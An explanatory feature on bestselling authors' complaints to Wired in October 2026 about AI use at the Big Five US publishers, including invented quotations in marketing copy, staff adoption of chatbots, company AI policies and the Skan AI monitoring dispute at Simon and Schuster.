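# What Bestselling Authors Told Wired About AI at Large Publishers

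## What happened, and how does a large publisher make and sell a book?

On 28 October 2026 the American technology magazine Wired published a feature in which bestselling authors complained about the use of AI at the largest US book publishers. The authors spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, a summary published the same day. One said that marketing copy, the text a publisher writes to sell a book, had included quotations that were not in the novel. Others suspected that their publishers had left marketing language or revisions to an AI tool, with results that did not entirely make sense. Wired also spoke to publishing employees, some of whom shared the authors' misgivings.

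### The five publishers

Five companies dominate trade publishing (books for general readers) in the United States: Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon and Schuster, Hachette and Macmillan. The industry calls them the Big Five. Publishers Weekly's *Over the Past 25 Years the Big Publishers Got Bigger and Fewer* (2022) recounts that there were six until Penguin and Random House merged in 2013. The group nearly shrank again when Penguin Random House tried to buy Simon and Schuster, but the US government went to court to stop the sale, and the investment firm KKR bought Simon and Schuster in 2023 instead.

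The other four belong to media groups. Bertelsmann, a German company, owns Penguin Random House. Bertelsmann's book businesses, including educational publishing, had sales of just under $6 billion in 2023, according to Publishers Weekly's *RELX Stays the World's Largest Publisher in 2024*. Holtzbrinck, also German, owns Macmillan. HarperCollins is part of News Corp, which reported publishing sales of $566 million for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, up 14.6 percent (Publishers Lunch, 2026). Hachette Book Group is the US arm of the French company Lagardère Publishing, in which Louis Hachette Group holds a majority stake, according to *Big 5 Publishers*, a guide on selfpublishing.com.

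### What the AI tools are

Most of the tools in dispute are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An LLM produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, including books, by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next piece well. When somebody types in a request, known as a prompt, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

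A prompt can be one line asking for a 150-word description of a novel, or it can include the whole manuscript. Either way, the answer will probably read smoothly, but it may contain a hallucination, which is false content that the model presents as fact, such as a line of dialogue that isn't in the book.

Pasting a manuscript into a prompt does not by itself train the model. The text affects that one answer, but the model's settings don't change. The manuscript becomes training data only if the company that runs the service keeps it and later uses it to develop a model. Publishers and authors therefore care about which kind of system an employee uses.

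A consumer-facing AI system is a chatbot open to the public, and its settings may let the company train on what users enter. The Authors Guild (2026), a professional organisation for American writers, notes that all the common chatbots have a setting to opt out of this training, but someone has to change it. An internal AI system is a tool that a publisher licenses or builds for its staff, usually on terms that bar such training. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), an account of an earlier Wired feature, reports that several HarperCollins editors asked whether they could put a full manuscript into an "open-loop" tool, as people in publishing call the public kind, and the legal department told them not to.

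A personal chatbot account and a company's licensed internal system can run on the same model, so they may give much the same answer to the same request. They differ in what can happen to the manuscript afterwards. An internal system can keep an unpublished novel confidential, but the model can still invent a quotation.

### One novel, from the agent to the bookshop

Fiction writers usually finish a manuscript unpaid and then look for a publisher, according to *Contracts in Publishing* (2024), a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The guide describes practice in many countries, and individual American contracts differ from it in their details.

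The novelist's literary agent, who earns a fixed percentage of the author's income, may suggest changes before sending the manuscript to editors. The agent advises on any offers, but the author decides which to accept. In Page One Media's *How AI is Changing Publishing and Book Promotion*, the book publicist Sarah Russo explains that agents look out for submissions written by AI, and that some now use Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text. An editor could also use AI, for example by asking an LLM to summarise the manuscript, assess it or draft the rejection letter.

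An editor who wants to buy the novel has to persuade colleagues. According to Writers & Artists, editors at British houses make their case at an acquisitions meeting with sales, marketing, publicity and rights staff. Large American houses work in a similar way. The company makes the final decision because it is putting up the money. Russo expects publishers to use AI at this stage to forecast finances and estimate how many copies to print.

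If the publisher makes an offer, the agent negotiates the contract and the author signs it. In the usual trade deal, the author keeps the copyright and grants the publisher an exclusive licence. The publisher pays for editing, production, distribution and marketing. It also pays the author a royalty, a share of the revenue from sales, and normally an advance, a guaranteed sum that it recovers from those royalties. An LLM could compare drafts of the contract or suggest wording. More importantly, the contract settles who can overrule whom at later stages, and recent contracts may also cover AI.

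Editing begins with the novel's plot, characters and pace. The editor proposes changes, which the author has to consider but need not accept. If the manuscript does not meet the terms of the contract, the publisher can decline to publish it. In many countries authors also have a legal right to prevent changes that would damage their reputation. WIPO notes that American law gives that kind of protection only to visual artists, so an American novelist depends mostly on the contract. An editor could ask an LLM for a critique or rewritten passages, and the author could not be sure where the suggestions came from.

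A copyeditor then corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation and looks for inconsistencies, such as a character whose eyes change colour between chapters. This person is usually an outside contractor, according to Andrews's *Trad Publishing Editing and Production Glossary*. A publisher's rule on AI therefore has to cover freelancers working on their own computers. Spelling and grammar checkers are old and cause little argument, but tools that rewrite whole sentences are more contentious. The author reviews the copyedit and later the proofs (the typeset pages), and can still object. But under a common contract clause, an author who does not return the proofs in time has in effect approved them.

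The cover is designed at the same time. In Penguin Random House's *The Book Lover's Guide to Publishing Part 3* (2017), a designer describes reading the manuscript and a brief, developing ideas with an art director, and showing them to the editor and publisher, who choose one and send it to the author for approval. Some contracts give the author only consultation, which means the publisher must ask for the author's opinion but doesn't have to follow it. Marketing staff and the larger retailers often have a say as well. The AI tool at this step would more likely be an image generator than an LLM, perhaps one built into design software such as Photoshop. Russo calls jacket design an easy first step for publishers, partly because nobody has to enter the full text of the book.

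An editor, an assistant or a marketing copywriter usually writes the back-cover description, the catalogue entry, the advertisements and the text for online retailers, and the publisher has final approval. The author may have a right to approve the cover description, or only to comment on it. For other marketing materials, WIPO describes sharing them with the author only as best practice. This work looks well suited to an LLM because the texts are short, follow familiar patterns and have to exist in many versions. The complaint about invented quotations also arose from this work. The author is the person most likely to notice a quotation that isn't in the novel, but may not see the copy until it is public.

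Publicists try to get the novel reviewed and its author interviewed. They write press releases and pitches to journalists, whom they find through databases that now include AI. Russo checks the recommendations from one of these databases, Muck Rack, and finds that nine out of ten do not fit. She also describes platforms that compile a list of podcasts, write the pitches and send them with hardly any human involvement. The publisher runs the campaign, but the author normally approves the biography and photograph that go out with it.

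Finally, sales staff persuade shops and online retailers to stock the book. The publisher sets the price and negotiates the discount, and the retailer decides how many copies to order. AI could help with sales forecasts, or with the keywords and categories that lead online shoppers to a book. Selling starts months before publication, so the publisher often needs a cover and a description while the text is still changing. As a result, the marketing copy can contain a sentence that the author cut during editing, even if no one used AI.

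An author has the most control over the text of the novel and the least over the material used to sell it. An AI tool is easiest to use for that sales material. A few lines of summary may be enough for a prompt, and the author has the least right to see the result.

### Three uses of AI that are easy to confuse

An author may use AI to write. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel after people online accused its author of generating parts of it with AI. The author denied this and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). Two months later readers found citations in a non-fiction book by Steven Rosenbaum that chatbots had apparently made up, including quotations from a living psychologist. Authors as well as publishers can therefore introduce invented quotations. The Authors Guild advises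 writers that not every use of AI raises the same concerns, and looking up a synonym is different from generating a chapter.

A publisher may use AI on an author's book at any of the steps above, and the authors complained to Wired about this. The dispute is over what the publisher's staff do with a novel after the author has written it, whether they say so, and who checks the result.

When AI companies train models on books, the dispute is about copyright, and it has been in the courts for several years. The Authors Guild and 17 fiction writers sued OpenAI in September 2023. In June 2025 federal judges ruled for Anthropic and Meta in two other cases, and the decisions may allow companies to train on copyrighted books if they obtain the copies legally, as Veltman (2025) reported for NPR in *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*. A court gave final approval in July 2026 to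 a $1.5 billion settlement of the authors' case against Anthropic, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Authors Guild's running record of its work on the subject.

One use of AI can lead to another. If an editor pastes a manuscript into a consumer chatbot and leaves the training setting on, an AI company may train on the book. If an editor suggests a rewrite that came from an LLM and the author accepts it without knowing where it came from, the finished novel contains AI text. That could be awkward for the author, because some publishers now ask authors to guarantee that they wrote the text without a text generator.

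### How the dispute reached the publishers

At first, authors directed most of their anger at AI companies, usually through lawsuits. In mid-2025, they began to press publishers as well.

- **27 June 2025:** More than 70 authors, among them Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, published an open letter asking the Big Five and other American publishers to restrict their use of AI. The accompanying petition gained over 1,100 signatures in less than a day, Veltman reported.
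- **16 April 2026:** The Authors Guild objected to reports that publishing professionals were entering manuscripts into consumer-facing systems without permission. It revised the statement on 22 April.
- **Early October 2026:** Wired published a feature on AI at HarperCollins, Simon and Schuster and Hachette, for which it had interviewed more than two dozen publishing workers, according to Bot Mutiny.
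- **28 October 2026:** Wired published the feature in which the bestselling authors gave their side.

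## What did the authors tell Wired, and how strong is the evidence?

The details below come from published accounts of the two Wired features, not the features themselves. The A.V. Club summarised the 28 October feature about authors, and Bot Mutiny gave the fullest account of the earlier one about staff. Wired may have printed numbers and replies that these accounts leave out.

The A.V. Club relays four complaints about how publishers treat authors and their books. One author also objected that publishers collect settlements from AI companies while using AI themselves. This objection is about inconsistency, so it doesn't depend on what happened to any one book.

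| Complaint | How many authors made it | Did they see anyone use AI? | Publisher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy contained quotations that were not in the novel | One | No sighting reported; the author saw the false quotations | None reported |
| The publisher "gaslit" the author who complained | The same author | Does not apply; the author took part in the exchange | The A.V. Club does not give the publisher's side |
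| Marketing language or revisions seemed to come from AI and did not entirely make sense | More than one, number not given | No, they inferred it | None reported |
| AI gives authors a reason to publish another way | One quoted, others mentioned | Does not apply | None reported |

### The false quotations

The complaint about false quotations is the most specific of the four and the easiest to believe. The author wrote the novel and could search the file for each quoted line, so the author is unlikely to be wrong about whether the words were there. But the author saw only the finished copy. The A.V. Club does not report that the author watched anyone use an AI tool, or that the publisher admitted using one.

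A false quotation could also come from a hurried copywriter who put quotation marks around a paraphrase, or who copied a sentence from an early draft that the author later cut. But an author would probably recognise a sentence from a draft, and a copywriter who has the book has little reason to make up a line. LLMs make up quotations often enough that The A.V. Club calls it a known issue, so AI is the most likely source. Employees of HarperCollins, Simon and Schuster and Hachette had already told Wired that publishers were using LLMs to write publicity and back-cover copy. The A.V. Club doesn't name the author's publisher, so it's unclear whether it is one of those three.

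False quotations can get past a publisher. In *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026), Steven Rosenbaum describes how 26 quotations in his non-fiction book failed to hold up, despite five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Those errors were in the text of the book, which editors read closely, and marketing copy usually gets less scrutiny.

### What the publisher said when the author complained

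To gaslight people is to make them doubt what they have seen or remember. The A.V. Club reports that the author used this word for what happened, but it doesn't give the publisher's reply. The reply matters because anyone with a copy of the novel could disprove an employee's claim that the quotations were in it, whereas an employee who denied that AI had written the text might have been honestly mistaken.

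The second possibility is realistic at a company of this size. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, points out that large corporations don't always know what their thousands of employees are doing. The person who answers an author's complaint may not have written the copy, and may not know whether a colleague or a freelancer used a chatbot. Gaslighting implies intent, which one side's description of one exchange cannot establish.

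### Copy and revisions that did not make sense

Other authors had only "gotten the sense," as The A.V. Club puts it, that their publishers were leaving work to AI. They judged from the text itself, which is weak evidence because people wrote clumsy blurbs and proposed baffling revisions long before LLMs existed.

Working conditions also make it harder to infer AI use from careless writing. Bot Mutiny reports that one publishing employee told Wired that large teams had shrunk to five or six people who were handling two or three times as many books. Overworked people write worse copy, and they also have more reason to use a chatbot. Some staff said they had reluctantly turned to AI for this reason.

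The amount of publicity material that publishers send out suggests why they might be tempted to use AI for it. In *How Publishers Should Make Use of AI*, the author and critic John Warner (2026) counted about 56 emails from publishers in five days, promoting around 70 books, which is roughly as many as Warner covers in a year. Given the industry's thin margins, Warner was not surprised to read that the Big Five were turning to AI for publicity.

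Evidence from inside the companies therefore supports the suspicion about marketing language much more than the suspicion about revisions. According to Bot Mutiny, the uses of AI that staff described to Wired were emails to literary agents, publicity and back-cover copy, cover art and marketing materials, not editing an author's manuscript.

A similar suspicion about rejection letters has some support. Earlier in 2026, literary agents began to suspect that particular editors at Big Five publishers were using AI to write these letters, and employees at three of the companies told Wired they believed the agents were right. Experienced readers can apparently detect signs of AI in prose, although the employees were also reporting a belief. Friedman thinks an author who receives odd editorial notes could probably identify AI use only through a long conversation with the editor, who would struggle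 to discuss a book without having read it properly.

### Thoughts of leaving

One author asked Wired what the point of a traditional publisher was if it would hand everything to a machine, and why authors couldn't do that themselves. The A.V. Club adds that publishers' insistence on AI is pushing authors to consider other ways of publishing, but it mentions no author who has left a traditional publisher.

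This complaint is evidence of how angry the authors are, but it adds no information about what publishers do with AI. It may still matter commercially, because a bestselling author has readers who will look for the next book wherever it appears, which makes the threat to leave more credible than a beginner's.

### Who is forcing whom?

The A.V. Club's subheadline describes the Big Five as "forcing AI tools into the workflow", but none of the authors quoted in the article uses that word. The article also describes companies shoving AI down people's throats, so its writer clearly has a view. "Forcing" could refer to three situations, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

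Neither The A.V. Club nor Bot Mutiny reports a case of a publisher requiring an author to use AI. Publishers press authors not to use it, and some ask for a guarantee that no text generator wrote the book. Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) reports that several releases fell through earlier in the year after allegations that the authors had used AI.

The authors describe a publisher using AI on an author's book without asking, and this is the claim the accounts support best. Bot Mutiny, citing Wired's earlier feature, reports that at least three of the Big Five had brought AI into their publishing work without public disclosure or authors' consent. Emma Dries, a literary agent who used to work in editorial at HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, let Wired print her name and asked publishers to be clear about what they are using and when.

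Staff say outright that AI writes marketing text, but the evidence that employees also paste whole manuscripts into chatbots is weaker. Agents told Wired that they feared this, and some have added contract clauses against it, but their fear doesn't show that it has happened. The Authors Guild wants publishers to get an author's written permission before anyone uploads a work to any AI system, and HarperCollins's legal department has ruled out public tools for full manuscripts.

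Accounts conflict on whether managers tell employees to use AI. HarperCollins staff said the company had "voluntold" dozens of them to become "AI Champions", meaning they had volunteered in name only. Simon and Schuster said its tools were optional, and Macmillan said its leadership had issued no directive to use Google's Gemini in the publishing process.

A survey of the wider industry suggests that employees are often pressured to use AI even when they aren't ordered to. The Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade organisation, and its Canadian counterpart BookNet Canada collected 771 responses in 2026. According to Literatur & Technologie's *KI im Buchmarkt 2026*, a German article on the results, management was driving AI adoption in 61 percent of companies with more than 100 employees, while teams were driving it in only 10 percent. Many employees reported subtle pressure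 to use AI tools without training, a clear plan or uses that suited their work, and 57 percent had a negative view.

Authors object that publishers gave them no say. That complaint is better supported than the claim of "forcing", which describes the authors' situation poorly because nobody in these accounts made them use AI.

### What anonymity hides

The authors' fear of retaliation is easy to understand. A publisher decides whether to buy an author's next book, how many copies to print and how much to spend on promotion. An author under contract for two more novels would have to keep working with the people they accused.

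Authors are much more willing to criticise AI in general under their own names. Many signed the open letter of June 2025, and Michigan Public (2025) lists Jodi Picoult, Olivie Blake and Paul Tremblay among the well-known writers who signed after its release. The letter asked publishers not to replace staff with AI, even partially, and to hire only human audiobook narrators. Signing an industry-wide letter with a thousand others is much safer than accusing one's own publisher of making up quotations. This makes the anonymous authors' stated reason for withholding their names more believable.

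However, anonymity makes the claims harder to check. Without the novel's title, a reader cannot compare the marketing copy with the book to confirm that the quotations were false, find out whether the publisher corrected them, or learn which company was responsible. A reader also cannot tell whether the author with the false quotations is the same person who asked what publishers were for, so the Wired feature might rest on many separate bad experiences or on a few.

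The authors' motives are also hidden. An author may be in a dispute with the publisher over money or disappointed by a book's sales. Warner, writing about this kind of disappointment, says authors focus on their own books and believe each deserves the publisher's full effort. He admits to wondering why his own books haven't won a particular interview, though he calls such thoughts delusional. A disappointed author could easily mistake a dull press release for AI writing.

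Anonymity also makes it hard for the publisher to reply, because no company can investigate a complaint about an unnamed book or deny it convincingly. The lack of a specific denial is therefore very little evidence that the complaint is true.

Wired may still have checked the authors' claims. Reporters normally know who their anonymous sources are and can ask for documents, and a page of marketing copy would have been easy to provide. The A.V. Club doesn't say whether Wired saw one. The report of false quotations is believable, but it comes from a single person, and nobody outside the magazine and the publisher can check it.

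### How typical are these accounts?

The Big Five publish thousands of books a year, but the A.V. Club summary contains only one definite report of false quotations. People with a grievance are also more likely to talk to a reporter. To find out how common the problem is, researchers would have to ask many authors whether their publisher had used AI on their books, whether it had told them and whether the result contained errors. No 2026 survey of authors appears to have done this, though existing surveys measure related things.

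Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran an anonymous survey of 332 people in British fiction publishing between February and May 2025. The respondents were 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 other professionals. Collett also ran focus groups and interviews, and held a forum for novelists and publishers. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers, so most could have experienced what the authors described to Wired.

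The results appear in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, published in November 2025. Among the novelists:

- 51 percent thought that AI was likely to replace their work entirely.
- 59 percent said they knew that developers had trained LLMs on their work without permission or payment.
- 39 percent said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to lower their income in future.
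- 33 percent used AI in their own writing process, mainly for tasks such as looking up information.
- 97 percent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, and 87 percent about it writing even short sections.
- 43 percent were "extremely negative" about using AI to edit text, and about 8 percent used it to edit their own.

None of these figures measures how often publishers use AI on novelists' books. The figure for editing is the most relevant to the complaints in Wired, and it suggests that an editor who used AI without telling the author would run a high risk of offending them. But novelists were far less united against AI editing than against AI writing.

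The study also helps in judging the suspicions that authors reported. Most of the novelists in it believed that AI companies had taken their work, and most expected to lose money. People who feel that way have good reason to watch for AI in what their publishers send them, but they are also more likely to see it where it isn't. Some of the novelists feared that readers could damage their reputations by wrongly suspecting them of using AI.

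Another survey covered 1,481 working writers, including 291 fiction authors. Most of the writers saw AI as both a threat and an opportunity, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). The survey found that 61 percent used AI tools, and they estimated that the tools made them 31 percent more productive on average. Only 7 percent had published AI-generated text. These figures describe writers' own use of AI, and they show that the profession does not reject AI altogether, even if bestselling authors criticized it in Wired.

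In October 2026 the Society of Authors, which represents writers in Britain, withdrew from an Ethical AI Charter for the creative industries about a week after helping to launch it. It did so after a backlash from members, as The Bookseller reported in *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*. The society then used its *AI Charter feedback form* to ask members whether a charter to encourage accountability over AI in publishing has any value in principle, and gave removing the word "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change. The backlash suggests that members feel strongly, but the form collects opinions about a charter, so even a full set of answers would not show what publishers have done.

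The BISG survey covers publishers' use of AI from the industry's perspective. Literatur & Technologie reports that the share of organisations using AI rose from 48 percent in 2025 to 63 percent in 2026. The share was 61 percent among publishers and 88 percent among organisations of all kinds with more than 100 employees. Meanwhile, the share of individuals who used AI personally fell from 46 to 38 percent.

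BISG invited anyone working in the book supply chain to take part, so the respondents were volunteers. Some of the change between the two years may come from different people answering. The survey was also a poor fit for authors with a traditional publisher. Dan Holloway writes in *BISG Launches 2026 AI Survey* that he tried the form and found a box for indie authors, but they publish their own books and can't report on how a large company treats them. The results make it very likely that any given large publisher uses AI somewhere, but they don't show how often its marketing copy is wrong.

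### Friedman's assessment

Friedman reached much the same conclusion about how widespread AI is. In September 2026 she wrote that every major publisher uses it as part of normal business, even if editors and designers do not use it in creative work. She expects it to become difficult to find agents, editors, marketers or publishers who avoid it completely. The following month she told Marketplace that the biggest publishers had all said they use AI in some form in their operations, while promising to protect authors and human creativity.

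She still thinks the panic among writers online reflects little of what happens at agencies and publishing houses. In her experience, most people in publishing use AI to save time in a slow, modestly paid job, and they don't want to harm authors. She advises writers to read a publisher's AI policy, or to ask if they can't find one, and says they can generally trust the answer.

Friedman published this before either Wired feature appeared, so it is not a reply to the bestselling authors. It also conflicts with their complaints less than its title suggests, because an employee who only wants to save time can still send out a false quotation. Friedman says that whether people in publishing use AI skilfully is a separate question.

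The main disagreement is over whether to trust publishers. Friedman thinks authors should ask their publishers and mostly believe the answers, whereas one author told Wired that when they complained to a publisher, the answer felt like gaslighting. Friedman has reported on publishing for years and knows of many more cases than one novelist does, but she too relies on what people in the business tell her and gives no count. She warns that anyone with access to a manuscript can put it into an AI tool without saying so, and that authors cannot really protect themselves against this. If undisclosed use is that hard to detect, her sources could miss it as easily as authors do.

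## What do the five publishers do with AI, and what do they say about it?

Friedman advises authors to look for a publisher's AI policy, but some publishers disclose much more than others. Hachette has posted a long list of possible uses online. Penguin Random House offers general principles in Britain and a page of guidance for its American authors, but that page covers how authors and illustrators use AI. For HarperCollins, Simon and Schuster and Macmillan in the United States, the best information comes from employees and short replies to reporters.

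The employees spoke to Wired anonymously to protect their jobs, and their quotations below are again second-hand. The policies come from the companies' own websites and are better evidence of what a company allows than of what its staff do.

Publishers have a commercial reason to say little. Friedman told Marketplace that everyone in the business is trying not to offend readers, who mostly dislike AI. In a guide for writers, Friedman writes that AI companies are pitching to virtually every publisher, but that very few announce their plans.

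### Macmillan

In 2024 Macmillan held a welcome party for NOA, an AI chatbot for its employees. The company encouraged them to use it for performance review goals, emails, market research and brainstorming, according to The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*, which summarizes Wired's 28 October feature. One employee found the chatbot counterproductive, and Macmillan eventually phased it out.

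These were mostly office tasks, and none of them would have put AI text into a novel. They were generally harmless, except possibly the emails, since publishers also send emails to authors and agents.

Macmillan is now trying to bring in Google's Gemini. Kelly Collins, its vice president of communications and community, told Wired that the leadership had issued no directive to use Gemini in any part of the publishing process, "including to evaluate submission letters from agents". A submission letter is the pitch an agent sends with a manuscript. Collins's denial covers only orders from the leadership, so an editor could still choose to run agents' letters through Gemini, and a lower-level manager could suggest it.

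Pan Macmillan, Macmillan's British sister company under Holtzbrinck, is far more open. It has a page with what it calls its disclosure of AI use, which lists summarising documents, research, data analysis and transcribing meetings. The page also lists generating ideas, text, images, audio, video, marketing content and metadata (information that helps shops and readers find a book, such as subject categories and keywords). Pan Macmillan says its suppliers do not train public AI models on its copyright material. It also promises to label content that is "significantly AI-generated", so that readers can assume a person wrote everything else.

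Checking is the weak point. Pan Macmillan says people review AI-assisted content before publication "when appropriate", which lets the company decide when to review. Anyone who compared the marketing copy with the novel would have caught the false quotations that the author described to Wired.

The British page does not bind the American company. But Holtzbrinck owns CHAPTR, an AI company that Pan Macmillan works with, so the group has no objection to AI in publishing.

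### HarperCollins

A current HarperCollins employee told Wired that senior leaders had bought licences for Claude months earlier but "very quickly realized they didn't know how to implement them", Bot Mutiny reports. The "AI Champions", who included junior and senior staff, then had to come up with uses for them in monthly brainstorming sessions.

At one of these sessions in spring 2026, some employees raised the legal, ethical and environmental effects of AI. One attendee recalled that a person leading the meeting dismissed these as "the cost of doing business". Bot Mutiny does not give that person's rank, so this single recollection does not establish company policy.

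Staff said HarperCollins had also bought licences for ChatGPT and Jasper. Jasper is a platform for producing marketing material, so a publisher would have little reason to buy it except to help write copy that promotes its books. The purchase doesn't show how much of that copy AI now writes, or who checks it.

The legal department's ban on putting full manuscripts into public tools protects authors, but several editors had to ask, which suggests that the company bought the licences before giving staff clear rules.

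HarperCollins did not respond to Wired, so only the employees' version is public. The company has been more open about deals involving the books themselves. In November 2024 it became the first of the Big Five to license books for AI training, according to Friedman's guide. The deal covered older non-fiction titles. Each author could accept or refuse, and those who accepted reportedly received $2,500 per title. In spring 2026 HarperCollins announced partnerships with AI firms, including Toonstar, to turn particular works into short videos and animations.

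None of the accounts of Wired's reporting describes HarperCollins giving authors a similar choice about Claude or Jasper. HarperCollins could ask authors before using AI to promote their books, as it does before licensing them for training, but it would have to ask far more often.

### Simon and Schuster

In May 2024 Simon and Schuster held a contest for the best uses of AI, with $10,000 for the winner. Staff also told Wired about a more recent workshop with representatives of OpenAI, where one recommended use of ChatGPT was writing emails to literary agents.

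One employee told Wired that the company had eased off promoting AI after repeated complaints at its town halls, which are meetings open to all staff. This supports the company's position that nobody has to use AI, since a company with a firm mandate would have been less likely to give way.

Wibke Grutjen, Simon and Schuster's global chief marketing and communications officer, told Wired that staff in every department can use a limited number of "enterprise-level AI tools", meaning licensed internal systems. The company forbids any tool it has not vetted and approved, so an editor who pasted a manuscript into a personal chatbot account would be breaking its rules.

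Grutjen does not say what authors most want to know: which tools are approved and whether employees may use them for back-cover copy. The statement also includes no promise to tell authors.

### The Skan AI dispute

In autumn 2026 the argument at Simon and Schuster shifted from software that generates text to software that monitors employees' work. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Publishing’s ‘Voluntold’ AI Revolt, a Case Study for Every Industry*, describes Skan AI as software that maps workflows and finds what a company could automate. Such products generally record activity on employees' computers, such as which programs they open, in what order and for how long. The software combines these records into a map of each process, and managers look for steps they could automate. Neither Parekh nor Bot Mutiny lists exactly what data the product would have collected at Simon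 and Schuster.

In the weeks before Wired's early October feature, word spread among employees that the company was running a trial of Skan AI. Wired reported that this was "at the apparent urging of KKR", the investment firm that owns the publisher. Employees began collecting signatures on an open letter to the chief executive, Greg Greeley, in which they expressed "strong opposition" and asked him to commit to not bringing in Skan AI "or other similar software". Many worried about surveillance and about a feature called "automation discovery", which they thought the company might use to shadow and then replace them.

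Someone raised these concerns with Greeley on 5 October. In a memo to all employees the next day, he confirmed that the company had been exploring Blueprint, a Skan AI product, but said that "no decision has been made" to use it or any other tool to monitor productivity or analyse workflows. He added that he had not seen the materials about this early exploration until the day before.

Staff had asked for a promise never to use such software, but in his memo Greeley told them only that the company hadn't decided. They had also heard about a trial, while he wrote of an exploration. The difference matters if the software had already recorded anyone's work. If Greeley learned of the project so late, somebody else at the company or at KKR must have started it, but the accounts don't identify who. There appears to be no public report of a decision since the memo.

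Greeley, who was fairly new as chief executive, told Publishers Weekly (2026) in March that KKR still wanted the company to grow, and praised a KKR programme that gives employees shares in the company. Since KKR's purchase, Simon and Schuster had bought three businesses overseas, added imprints in the United States and greatly expanded its distribution business. Employees with shares gain if automation makes the company more valuable, but that is poor compensation for those who lose their jobs.

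A recent case at Meta makes the fear among Simon and Schuster's employees easier to understand. Parekh recounts that in April 2026 Meta began recording how its American staff used their computers, including what they typed and clicked on, to train AI agents that would do similar work. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta paused it in June after an internal security lapse exposed some of the data. There is no evidence that Simon and Schuster planned to train AI on its staff.

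### Hachette

Hachette Book Group has the most detailed policy of the five. Its *Author AI FAQ* (2025) dates from November 2023 and was last updated in March 2025. It distinguishes "operational" uses of AI, which help the company provide its publishing services or bring books to readers, from "creative" uses, which replace the work of a human author, designer, illustrator or translator. Hachette says it will avoid creative uses, or at least get consent from the relevant rights holders first.

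The rules for staff differ for public and private tools. Employees and contractors may not enter authors' work or confidential information into large public models that train on what users submit. Before anyone uses a private tool, the legal and information security teams and an AI Working Group review it. The Working Group must find that the tool is useful to authors and consistent with company policy. Even then, employees may use it only for operational work.

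When Hachette updated the FAQ, it was testing several generative AI tools but had not authorised any for the whole company. That was more than a year and a half ago. By October 2026 Hachette employees were telling Wired that AI was in daily use, so either the company has since approved some tools or staff are using them without approval.

An annex to the FAQ gives examples of operational uses. They include:

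- checking spelling, syntax and grammar, and formatting text for the page
- identifying AI-generated submissions, plagiarism and pirated copies
- writing descriptions of images for blind readers of ebooks
- finding comparable titles in Hachette's catalogue
- creating keywords and subject codes
- analysing the themes of a book, recommending books and flagging content that might upset readers
- preparing scripts and pronunciation guides for audiobook narrators
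- generating short marketing text and social media material

The last item is the closest to the authors' complaint. Publishers Weekly reported that Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, picked out the same item while discussing how hard it is to separate operational from creative work. Hachette concedes in the FAQ that the two can be difficult to distinguish.

The annex also complicates the charge that publishers use AI without public disclosure. Anyone can read the FAQ online, although Hachette describes it as a reference for its authors and "not meant for distribution". A Hachette author who had read it would know that AI might write advertisements, but not whether it had written those for a particular book, because the company describes the annex as a list of uses it "may" deploy.

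In October 2026 a Hachette spokesperson repeated the distinction to Wired, saying the company supports AI for operational purposes that help books reach more readers, but does not support creative uses, "including communicating with our authors and partners". That exclusion is broader than the one in the FAQ, which does not list correspondence as creative work.

Parekh reports that the agents compared rejection letters from the same editors and came to suspect that AI had written some of them. This suspicion is more serious for Hachette, where an AI-written letter would break the company's stated rule, than for Simon and Schuster, where it would be close to what the OpenAI workshop recommended. No company has confirmed that any particular letter came from AI.

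RealClearBooks' *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (2026), an excerpt from a longer article, states that Hachette had negotiated with the company Alighieria to integrate AI correction tools into its production process. The evidence it quotes is weaker than the claim. Alighieria's co-founder, Antonio J. Rodríguez, confirmed that his company was talking to Hachette but said he couldn't share many specifics. Hachette did not respond. An employee of Little, Brown, a Hachette imprint, said staff were "happy to learn about AI tools that help production editors with repetitive tasks".

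Conversations with a supplier are normal and do not mean that Hachette has bought anything. A tool that corrects spelling would fit the annex, which lists error checking. If the tool rewrote an author's sentences, Hachette would have trouble calling it operational.

Hachette UK makes the same distinction in a much shorter statement. It adds photographers to the people whose creative work AI should not replace, and says it opposes "machine creativity". It doesn't list permitted uses, so its authors have less information than American ones.

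### Penguin Random House

Employees have revealed the least about Penguin Random House, the largest of the five. Wired's early October feature covered HarperCollins, Simon and Schuster and Hachette. For the later feature, Wired spoke to employees at all five publishers, according to The A.V. Club, which does not mention any tool or task at Penguin Random House.

The company's most general public statement comes from its British arm. Penguin Random House UK's *Penguin's approach to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says that the company has used some form of AI for at least a decade. Its data scientists, for example, built tools to forecast sales and manage stock. Those tools predict numbers from past numbers and do not generate text. The company adopted three principles for generative AI, which is newer: it will champion human creativity, defend the intellectual property of its authors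 and artists, and use generative AI "selectively and responsibly" where there is a clear case for it.

Penguin Random House also promises on the page that talented people will shape every one of its books from beginning to end. This promise is easy to keep, because an editor or copywriter who uses an LLM is still a person working on the book. The company doesn't say which tasks it has in mind or promise to tell authors about them. It says it expects to change its approach as the technology develops.

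In the United States, Penguin Random House's published advice addresses authors' use of AI. Its *News for Authors* (2026) announced a one-page guide on 24 September for authors and illustrators considering using AI in creative work.

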